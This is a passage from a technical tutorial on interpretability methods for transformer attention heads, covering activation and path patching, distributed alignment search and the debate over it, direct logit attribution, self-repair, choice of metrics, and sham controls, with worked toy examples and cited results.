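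A well-chosen donor separates the effect of the attention pattern from the effect of the values. For testing the pattern, "river lamp stone cloud . stone river lamp" is a better donor than "river lamp stone cloud . river lamp chair", which changes the query at position 8 but has no earlier "chair" to match. At the last position of the better donor, an induction head should attend to "stone", because "stone" followed "lamp" earlier. The values at the first five positions are the same as in the target, because the tokens there are the same and a position in this kind of model never receives information from later ones. Swapping in the donor's attention weights at position 8 should therefore make the head write "stone" instead of "cloud". For testing the values, the earlier donor that replaces w4 with w5 works well, since the head should attend to position 4 in both prompts.

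In models whose heads share value vectors, the researcher has to compute one head's new weighted sum separately and insert it at the input to the output projection.

Attention knockout is a cruder test of where a head reads, because it blocks attention from one position to another. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used it on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B to disable specific induction patterns. They had already found that ablating a small share of induction heads lowered performance on abstract pattern recognition by up to about 32%, to near random guessing. Because ablation removes everything a head writes, knockout adds evidence that the model depends on the induction pattern in particular.

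Setting an attention weight to zero after the softmax removes exactly one term from the head's contribution, but blocking the position before the softmax also increases the remaining weights so that they sum to one again. If a head had 0.9 of its attention on "cloud", blocking that position before the softmax would multiply its other weights by ten, and the model might fail because of what the head now writes from those other positions.

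### Holding the other heads' patterns fixed

Ablating a head can change the output in two ways. Later layers lose the information the head wrote, and later heads may attend to different positions. Pattern-preserving ablation removes the second effect. The researcher first runs the model normally and records every head's attention weights, then runs it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to use their recorded weights. The model recomputes the values and the MLP layers as usual in the second run.

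For the previous-token head in the running example, the two kinds of ablation should give very different results. Under ordinary ablation, the induction head no longer attends to position 4, and the model stops predicting "cloud". Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head uses the recorded attention weights, so it still attends to position 4 and copies "cloud", and the previous-token head would look nearly useless. Ablating the induction head should do similar damage in both cases, as long as that head raises the logit of "cloud" directly. It's worth running both kinds of ablation because the gap between their results measures how much of a head's effect depends on later attention patterns.

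*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) uses an ablation of this kind to test whether specialised heads make a model's predictions fit human reading times less well. Aoyama and Wilcox set one head's attention weights to zero at a time, which makes its activation zero, and kept the original attention of all other heads. In Pythia-70M, after about two billion training tokens, removing heads with high induction scores tended to improve the fit on one set of reading data. Results were mixed across other models and datasets. Because the other heads' attention was held fixed, even a consistent null result would not rule out that the removed heads matter through their effect on attention in later layers.

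*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how much of an effect usually runs through later attention patterns. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the residual stream at 18,221 sites in six small models, each site being one part of a sentence at one layer, and repeated the patches with all later attention patterns frozen. With the patterns frozen, copying the whole state kept 90% of its summed effect. Most of the effect therefore ran through values and MLP layers, although a total over so many sites is weak evidence about a specialised head such as the previous-token head.

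### Path patching

Path patching, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in a 2023 paper on localising model behaviour, tests one connection between a sending component and a receiving one. The method relies on projected contributions because they can be swapped in one receiver's input without directly changing any other component's input.

Suppose the sender is the previous-token head at position 4 and the receiver is the induction head's key at the same position. A suitable donor is "river lamp chair cloud . river lamp stone", in which the sender at position 4 writes information about "chair".

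1. Run the target prompt and record the stream $x_4$ that the induction head reads and the sender's contribution $c_h$. Run the donor prompt and record the sender's new contribution $c'_h$.
2. Compute a private copy of the stream for the receiver, $\tilde{x}_4 = x_4 - c_h + c'_h$, and normalise it as the model would.
3. Compute the receiver's key from $\tilde{x}_4$. Its value, and the inputs to every other component, still come from the original $x_4$.
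4. Run the target prompt with this one key replaced and let everything after it respond. Then measure the induction head's attention to position 4 and the logit of "cloud".

If the usual account of induction is right, both should fall, because the key now matches "chair" and the query still comes from "stone". Sending the same change into the value instead of the key should have much less effect. Ordinary patching of the sender's activation can't separate the key's effect from the value's, because the change reaches every later component.

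The formula in the second step measures only the direct connection between the two heads. If a researcher instead lets the MLP layers between them respond to the changed contribution, the result also includes routes through those layers. Both methods are legitimate, but a paper needs to specify which it used.

A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can write directly to the query, key and value inputs of 132 later heads, to 12 MLP layers and to the final output. That makes 409 possible receivers even before counting positions, so testing every connection takes a lot of computation. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) narrow the search by using the receivers' query and key matrices to identify which low-dimensional part of a written signal causes a head to attend where it does. They report that this finds the circuit for a given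 prompt in a single forward pass. The method covers only the part of a contribution that steers attention, so what a head passes on through values needs a separate test.

### Comparing sizes before and after the projection

The output projection can change an activation's length. Suppose $W_O^h$ stretches one direction of the activation by 3 and another by 0.1. Two activations of length 1, one along each direction, then produce contributions of length 3 and 0.1, which differ by a factor of 30.

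This can make a control experiment misleading. Suppose a researcher adds a meaningful vector to a head's activation, sees a large effect, then adds a random vector of the same length and sees none. The natural conclusion is that the model responds to the meaning of the first vector. But if the first lies along the strong direction and the random one lies mostly along weak directions, the second may have written almost nothing. For a random activation $u$ of length 1 in 64 dimensions, the average squared length of what the head writes is

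$$E\lVert u W_O^h \rVert^2 = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_{64}^2}{64},$$

where the $s$ values are the stretching factors of $W_O^h$. With one factor of 3 and 63 of 0.1, the typical length is 0.39, about an eighth of the length that the meaningful vector writes. The random vector looks inert for a trivial reason, so a sham vector needs to match the original's length after the projection.

A more basic problem with comparing activation lengths is that they partly depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. Doubling a head's value matrix and halving its block of $W_O$ would double the length of every activation $z_h$ without changing the head's effect on the rest of the model. More generally, replacing $W_V^h$ with $W_V^h R$ and $W_O^h$ with $R^{-1} W_O^h$ changes nothing downstream for any invertible matrix $R$. Comparing the length of $z_h$ between heads is therefore close to meaningless.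 The projected contribution stays the same under all these changes. For the same reason, it is better to compare a head's constant part $\mu_h$ with its varying part $\delta_h$ after projection, using $\mu_h W_O^h$ and $\delta_h W_O^h$.

Two contributions can have the same length after the projection and still differ in influence. Later layers respond more strongly to some directions than others, and each normalises the residual stream first, so a contribution of length 3 matters more in a stream of length 30 than in one of length 300. A contribution's effect on the answer also depends on its direction, in particular how closely it aligns with the answer's column of the unembedding matrix.

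### How editing one direction can mislead

Researchers often want to know which part of an activation carries a piece of information. They can patch along a single direction $d$ of length 1 and leave the rest alone:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + \big((a' - a)\cdot d\big)\, d ,$$

where $a$ is the target's activation and $a'$ the donor's. A popular method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $d$ by gradient descent, looking for the direction whose patch best changes the answer as intended.

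*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed in a component that plays almost no part in the behaviour. Its smallest example is a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ gives the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is zero times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and it comes only from the third unit, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second would affect the output if it changed but is zero for every input.

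Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The patch used the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which Makelov and colleagues call disconnected, to activate the second, which they call dormant. Patching either of these units alone would have left the output at 1.

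Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the two names came first, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to select the right name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found that it contributed little. They used DAS to find a direction for name order among that MLP's 3,072 hidden activations, then tested it on new names and sentence templates. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name.

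| What the patch replaces | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model on average gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. In the MLP, patching the full activation slightly favored the right answer, but patching one direction removed almost half of the logit difference. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of that effect. In the residual stream, the effect survived the same kind of test. Every direction there affects some later component, so the test defined "disconnected" as the part of the direction that the three main heads that choose the name do not read.

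An MLP in GPT-2 small is especially vulnerable because its output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it must map at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. A head's block of $W_O$ maps 64 numbers to 768, so it need not map any to zero, but weakly stretched directions can cause much the same problem. For the head that stretches one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, if two prompts differ by 10 along the weak direction and not at all along the strong one, patching the whole head changes its contribution by a vector of length 1. Patching only along the diagonal between the two directions moves the activation by 5 along each. This changes the contribution by 0.5 along one output direction and by 15 along the other, a large signal that neither prompt would have produced.

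### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction that describes this variation well will often have a disconnected part. They attribute this to the network's geometry and don't consider it a reason to dismiss the direction.

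They support this with the three-unit network. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal, but its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, also has a disconnected part. When they remove that part and patch from 5 into 1 again, the output is only 1.8, so the supposedly faithful direction loses 80% of its effect.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues incorrectly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The test still fails in the toy network, because removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves a vector along the same line, which also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the faithful one only 20%. The test cannot tell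 the two directions apart when there is only one output, so the evidence for the illusion has to come from GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also find that evidence weak, because the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components share the task in this circuit, so one that consistently removes almost half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the top answer by itself. This seems right to us as a point about measurement, and Wu and colleagues' objection doesn't explain the gap between 46.7% and −8%. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair, so it may have learned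 only to produce that one answer.

The same measurement issue affects the reply's results for single heads. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name order in each head of layer 8 and found that none changed any predictions. Heads 6 and 10 together changed fewer than 20% of predictions, while the layer's full attention output changed about 48%. They conclude that the information is spread across heads, and they may well be right. But the count of changed predictions would also be zero for a head that contributed a modest but real share of the logit difference.

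Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for their results, that the MLP contains two directions that both carry name order and normally cancel, and the patch separates them. They consider this unlikely, partly because DAS also found an effective direction when they gave the MLP random weights. Random weights contain no learned signals to cancel, so finding such a direction isn't good evidence that training put name order in the MLP.

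Tanyel and Ayvaz replace the argument over the word "illusion" with a comparison. They ask how far the effect of a learned direction exceeds the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. If $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation and $\Delta$ is the difference between donor and target, then for small changes

$$\text{effect of direction } d = (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta), \qquad \text{largest possible} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g \cdot \Delta + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\big).$$

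The whole patch has an effect of $g \cdot \Delta$. The effects of any full set of perpendicular directions add up to this total, so one direction can exceed it only if the combined effect of the others is negative. In the three-unit network, where the formula is exact, copying the whole hidden state from the input of 5 raises the output by 4. Copying only the best single direction raises it by about 8.3.

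DAS tends to find such directions when its training rewards ever larger effects. In the six small models, patching along its directions had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites. Freezing later attention patterns removed 58% of the summed excess, so many of these directions worked by making later heads attend to different positions. At the model's final state, where copying the full state reproduces the donor's answer exactly, DAS trained in the standard way had a median effect 1.64 to 3 times that of the full copy, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the full effect instead, the median difference was only 3%, so the excess comes mostly from the training objective.

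By this standard, even the score for the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. The direction may still be the right one, but the extra 17 points aren't evidence that it isolates name order more cleanly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested residual-stream states, but the formula also applies to a head's activation. Before claiming that a direction inside a head has an effect, a researcher should patch the whole head from the same donor and report both results. If patching the direction changes the answer but patching the whole head doesn't, the experiment shows what the head could be made to write, but not whether it ever writes this on its own.

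## What do changes in the output logits show?

A head's output affects the model's answer only through the logits. A researcher can calculate the head's contribution to a logit from a normal run, or change the head's activation, rerun the remaining layers and measure how much the logit changes. The two results often differ, so a researcher who makes a claim about a head has to specify which result supports it.

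### Direct logit attribution

A token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream, after normalisation, with the token's column of the unembedding matrix. The stream is a sum of contributions, so the logit difference between two tokens is also a sum, with one term for each component. The term for head $h$ is its direct logit attribution:

$$\text{DLA}_h = \frac{c_h \cdot (u_a - u_b)}{\sigma} .$$

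Here $c_h$ is the head's projected contribution at the last position, $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the columns for the right and wrong answers, and $\sigma$ is the number the final normalisation divides the stream by. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the channels and multiplies each channel by a learned factor, but researchers can build both steps into the columns.

The two heads in the earlier example contribute $(2, 2)$ and $(-1, 2)$. Set $\sigma$ to 1 and let $u_a - u_b$ be $(1, -1)$. Then

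$$(2,2)\cdot(1,-1) = 0, \qquad (-1,2)\cdot(1,-1) = -3 .$$

Head 1 writes a longer vector than head 2 (2.8 compared with 2.2), but it scores 0 because it raises both logits equally. Head 2 shifts the logit difference by 3 towards the wrong answer. Head 1's score of 0 applies only to this pair of tokens. If $u_a$ is $(1, 0)$ and a third token's column is $(0, 0)$, head 1 raises the right answer's logit by 2 relative to the third token's. A head that promoted names in general would show the same pattern in the Mary-and-John sentence.

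The calculation scores every head from one normal run, so finding candidates takes little compute. *COMPASS* (2026) uses a score of this kind to decide which heads to steer, meaning which heads' outputs to push in a chosen direction while the model solves mathematics problems. Steering those heads improved accuracy in three open models. Choosing heads by how well their activations reveal whether an answer is correct worked much worse, and cut Llama 3.1-8B's score on the MATH-500 problem set from 40.8% to 23.6%. The score is therefore good at finding heads that can change the answer when steered, but these results don't show whether the same heads determine the answer in a normal run.

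### What the fixed normalisation hides

The formula treats $\sigma$ as a constant, although the head's own contribution is part of the stream whose size determines $\sigma$. If removing the head shrinks the stream, $\sigma$ falls, and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the consequence for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation:

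$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE} ,$$

where $\sigma'$ is the value after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own share of the logit, calculated with the old $\sigma$. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. Removing the head takes away 0.51, but the rescaling adds back 0.30. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5.

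The same algebra applies to a logit difference, but the correction is usually smaller because the rescaling acts only on the gap between the two answers. If the right answer leads by 3, the rescaling adds 0.06 and the lead shrinks by 0.45.

Rushing and Nanda measured how the normalisation responds to ablating a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The attention and MLP parts of each layer in that model run in parallel, so only the normalisation can respond to a last-layer head. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct token's logit, the normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and all cases under zero ablation. For another head in the same layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's own contribution to it was positive. They suggest either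 freezing the normalisation during the ablated run or avoiding zero ablation.

### Direct and total effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the language of causal inference to define the total and direct effects of changing a component. The total effect is the change in the output when everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change in the output when the researcher holds every other component at its original value. Ablation measures the total effect. For zero ablation with a fixed $\sigma$, the direct effect is the direct logit attribution with its sign reversed. For any other replacement, it is the replacement's attribution minus the original's. Researchers usually report a head's direct effect with the sign of the attribution, so that a head supporting the right answer has a positive direct effect.

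A head can have a direct effect on a prediction only if it writes at the position where the model makes that prediction. The previous-token head in the running example writes at position 4, but the model predicts "cloud" at position 8, so the head's direct effect on "cloud" is zero even though the induction head depends on it. McGrath and colleagues see the same pattern on a larger scale, with early layers in their model having large total effects but almost no direct effects.

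A head can have a large direct effect but no total effect for at least two reasons. In the table below, "cloud" gets 2 logits from a head, from a later component, or from neither, depending on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Head's direct effect | Later component, normal run | Later component, head removed | Change in logit on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Erasure | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
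| Backup | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Head supplies an earlier step | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Under erasure, the later component cancels whatever the head writes, so the head does not influence the final logit. Under backup, the head supplies the 2 logits, but the later component would supply them if the head were absent. Ablating the head leaves the final logit unchanged in both cases. Telling them apart requires measuring the later component's direct effect in the normal run as well.

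Heads with high attribution can have only a modest effect when ablated. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) found this in a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a language model. They projected each head's output onto the difference between the vectors for "injection" and "benign", ignoring the normalisation. Removing the six heads that pushed most strongly towards correct detections lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by only 0.009 from about 0.91. They suspect that other heads compensate. This is plausible, but the result would be the same if many heads each contributed a little. Measuring the remaining heads' direct effects after the ablation would distinguish these explanations.

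Bouger and colleagues say their main limitation is that intermediate layers represent information differently from the last one, so projecting intermediate outputs onto the final logit direction may mislead. This concern is fair for total effects, but the projection correctly computes the direct effect of any layer, because what the layer writes stays in the residual stream until the model multiplies it by $W_U$.

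### Self-repair

Self-repair is when later components make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues found an early case in the Mary-and-John task. When they removed the heads that copy the right name, "backup" heads started copying it, and heads that normally lower that name's logit did so less.

McGrath and colleagues measured how common this is in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts with factual answers, such as which sport a named person plays. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts, and measured all the direct effects again.

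For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than before. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less.

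The later layers compensated in a fairly regular way. At layer 23, a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in their compensation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 2 logits would have a total effect of only about 0.6. Wang and colleagues had guessed that dropout, which randomly disables units during training, might lead models to learn this compensation. Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout and it still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary.

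These experiments removed whole layers, which contain many heads. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads and used ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data on which Pythia-1B was trained. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} .$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, the self-repair is $-0.3$, which means the ablation also damaged later components.

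They found self-repair in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted the effect of ablating the head there. On some tokens, the model assigned the right answer a higher logit without the head. So even if an average of 70% held for single heads, it would be of little use for correcting one ablation result.

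Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms of self-repair. The first is the change in normalisation, which their introduction says accounts for about 30% of the self-repair. However, their calculation divides by the head's direct effect and limits the ratio to between 0 and 100%, so it's best to treat the figure as rough. The second is erasure by a few neurons in later MLP layers, which erase less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

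They also report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired. So when Saldaña Ulloa found that removing GPT-2's best induction head did little, the reason could be simple overlap between heads rather than self-repair. Comparing the drop in the logit with the head's direct effect would help to tell which, because the two should be about equal under simple overlap, while self-repair makes the drop smaller.

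### Does anything respond to the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the "repair" seen after a head is ablated usually involves a later component that was already opposing the head's signal, in proportion to the signal's strength, and that ablation removes what it was opposing. A single ablation can't distinguish this from a response that starts only when the head is missing, because it compares only two strengths of the signal.

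They therefore varied the strength continuously. Four instruction-tuned models judged statements true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried a little over half of the effect on the verdict. Suppose such a neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner. Setting it to any value $v$ amounts to a dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2} .$$

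A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 puts it halfway between the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

A standard ablation can affect true and false statements differently. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3 for the true statement, which pushes the neuron well past the value that signals "false". For the false statement the dose is +3, which strengthens the correct signal. Averaging over both kinds of statement can hide the fact that the ablation damages one answer and helps the other. The same arithmetic applies to a single channel of a head's activation.

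If Ahmad and colleagues are right, a later component's contribution to the verdict should change with the dose along a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

with a negative slope $\gamma$ for a component that opposes the signal. A component that switches on only when the signal is lost should instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 downstream directions in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

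The evidence is good for this task and range of doses. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate doses show a smooth response, but that another smooth curve might fit too. They picked directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the ratio of 52 to 16 doesn't generalise to components in general. Their closest test of attention heads used the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

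Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures aren't directly comparable because Ahmad and colleagues moved neurons towards values from matching prompts, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas Rushing and Nanda inserted head outputs from unrelated text. The choice of score probably also contributes, since the difference between the "true" and "false" logits is less sensitive to rescaling than one token's full logit.

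Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, also found opposition in unablated models. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, some layers began to write in its direction.

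The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Direct attribution may therefore overstate a head's influence more in Llama than in GPT-2. This is an inference, because the measurements cover whole layers and the full residual stream rather than single heads and an answer direction. GPT-2 still shows self-repair, so opposition between neighbouring layers can't be the only cause of self-repair.

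Compensation can also change with further training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked a head that copies the right name in the Mary-and-John task, and found that its self-repair grew with continued fine-tuning on that task. An ablation result from one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair within the attention step, among the scores that go into the softmax, in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models. When one position is blocked, another can still carry much the same information.

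### Accuracy, probability, log-probability or logit difference

Whether an effect is visible can also depend on the metric. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 0.0% of simple addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. But the right answers had an average log-probability of −7.44 nats, or a probability of about 0.06%, which could still fall. On the copying prompts, the model was right 99.5% of the time, although its average log-probability of −0.83 nats means that it typically gave the right word less than half of the probability. Ablating a head can reduce that probability considerably while the right word remains the top answer.

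Probability avoids some of this loss of information, but it makes tasks hard to compare. Suppose an ablation lowers the log probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on both copying and arithmetic. The probability of the right answer falls by about 15 percentage points on copying and by 0.02 percentage points on arithmetic. A researcher who compared probabilities would conclude that the head is specific to copying, but the whole difference arises because the right answer was more probable on copying before the ablation.

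Log-probability has a weaker form of the same problem. The table shows the effect of lowering the right answer's logit by 1 while all other logits stay the same.

| Starting probability | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | −0.04 points | −1.00 nats | −1 |
| 44% | −21.6 points | −0.67 nats | −1 |
| 99% | −1.7 points | −0.02 nats | −1 |

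Log-probability works well when the model is unsure or wrong, but it barely changes when a head is removed if the model is nearly certain of the correct answer. The difference between the correct answer's logit and that of a fixed wrong answer reflects a given change in the logits equally, however confident the model is.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend logit difference, partly because measuring probability can miss heads that hurt the right answer. In the Mary-and-John task, two heads in GPT-2 small lower the right name's logit. Zhang and Nanda patched each head's activation from a normal prompt into an altered one, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. Under the altered prompt, the normal prompt's answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch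 could lower it by more than that. One of the two harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 needed for detection, but they detected both heads using logit difference. When they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

Their other argument concerns a head that raises the logits of all names. It would increase Mary's probability without helping the model choose Mary over John. The logit difference between the two names cancels this effect, as it does for head 1 in the two-head example. Log-probability, which Zhang and Nanda didn't test, has no floor, so it solves the problem with harmful heads, but it would still count a head that promotes names in general. Whether such a head should count depends on the claim. A study of why the model gives a name at all should include it, because it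 contributes to that behaviour.

Logit difference also has weaknesses. It leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, so it can stay constant while both answers fall below a hundred other words. It also doesn't show whether an increase came from a higher logit for the right answer or a lower logit for the wrong one. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of subject-verb agreement in several languages, addresses this by reporting the change in the correct verb form's logit alongside the change in the contrast between forms. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which patches 1,152 heads of a model that processes images and text, uses only the logit difference between the answer the patch should produce and the original answer. That is a reasonable way to choose candidate heads, but it can't show which answer's logit changed.

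Some studies avoid floors by filtering their examples. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) examines how misleading text changes a model's answer. It keeps a pair of prompts only if the answer changes between them and the winning answer leads by at least 0.10 in probability on both prompts. It reports each head's effect on both probability and logit. On one benchmark, 277 of 1,179 pairs passed the filter for Llama 3 8B. Filtering makes the patching results easier to interpret, but they cover only the roughly one quarter of pairs where persuasion clearly worked.

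### Checking what moved the score

Researchers might patch a head's activation from a prompt ending in "window" into a prompt ending in "cloud". If the logit of "window" then rises relative to that of "cloud", this suggests that the head carries "window". Comparing both logits with that of an unrelated word in neither prompt, such as "garden", tests this interpretation.

| Change in logits (window, cloud, garden) | Window minus cloud | Window minus garden | Smaller of the two |
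|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, 0, 0) | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| (0, −2, 0) | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| (+2, +2, 0) | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| (+2, +2, +2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller of the two differences is a three-answer margin, which rises only if "window" gains on both alternatives. A rise rules out a patch that merely suppresses "cloud", promotes both candidate answers, or promotes nouns in general. A head that suppresses "cloud" may still be an important cause of the answer, but it isn't the source of "window". Using several unrelated words of similar frequency would be safer than using one, because the patch might affect "garden" in particular. The margin doesn't seem to be an established metric. The closest published reasoning is Zhang and Nanda's case of the head that promotes every name.

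Another check is to remove only the part of the write that points along the answer direction. With $d = u_a - u_b$, that part is

$$c_\parallel = \frac{c_h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d .$$

For head 2 in the two-head example, $c_\parallel$ is $(-1.5, 1.5)$, and removing it leaves $(0.5, 0.5)$, which favours neither answer. If the head works by writing the answer directly, removing $c_\parallel$ should have most of the effect of removing the whole head, and removing the remainder should have little effect. If removing the remainder has the larger effect, the ablation result came from something else the head wrote, such as a signal for later heads, or from a general disturbance.

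The experiment has to subtract $c_\parallel$ at the head's own layer and recompute the later layers, because subtracting it from the final residual stream would only reproduce the direct attribution. Even then, a positive result doesn't prove that the head's effect is purely direct, since later components that lower a predicted word's logit may depend on the same direction.

The known published example of this operation uses a different kind of direction. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which studies a model's choices about pain and pleasure, removed the part of an attention layer's output that lay along a direction for good versus bad feeling. The gap between the options didn't change. However, the non-zero changes the paper reports for single heads are all 0.063, close to one sixteenth, which is the rounding step for values between 8 and 16 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format.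 If the model computed its logits in that format, rounding could have hidden smaller effects, so this kind of test is best run at higher precision.

The strictest check requires the patched model to rank a different answer first, which rules out score changes that don't affect behaviour. For instance, *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports an intervention that raised the donor answer's log-probability by 0.222 without changing the order of the answers. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applies the check by counting how often the patched model gives the donor's answer and how often it keeps its own. Patching one attention route changed answers to the donor's when the prompts differed in one input quantity, but not when they differed in either of two others. This result is more informative than a rise in a logit alone.

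A head can fail this test and still matter, as the dispute between Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues showed, because patching one of several heads that contribute to an answer may never change the top answer by itself. The result also depends on how close the answers' logits were before the patch. A patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.5 changes the top answer if the original answer led by 0.2, but not if it led by 5. Two heads tested on different prompts can therefore have the same effect on the logits but very different success rates, unless the researcher matches the prompts by their starting margin.

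## Which sham and null controls does each level need?

Almost any change to a head's activation changes the logits, and a large enough change will hurt performance whatever the head does. To support a claim about a particular head, a researcher has to show that the effect of intervening on it differs from that of a less meaningful change. A sham control repeats the real intervention without the ingredient the claim is about. A null distribution is the range of effects that the same procedure produces for heads or vectors with no claimed role.

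### When noise works as well as a donor

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives a good example of a sham that changes how a patching result should be read. The paper studies the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models during training. Early in training, the models prefer the repeated name, "John", for a period. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model gave the right name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts.

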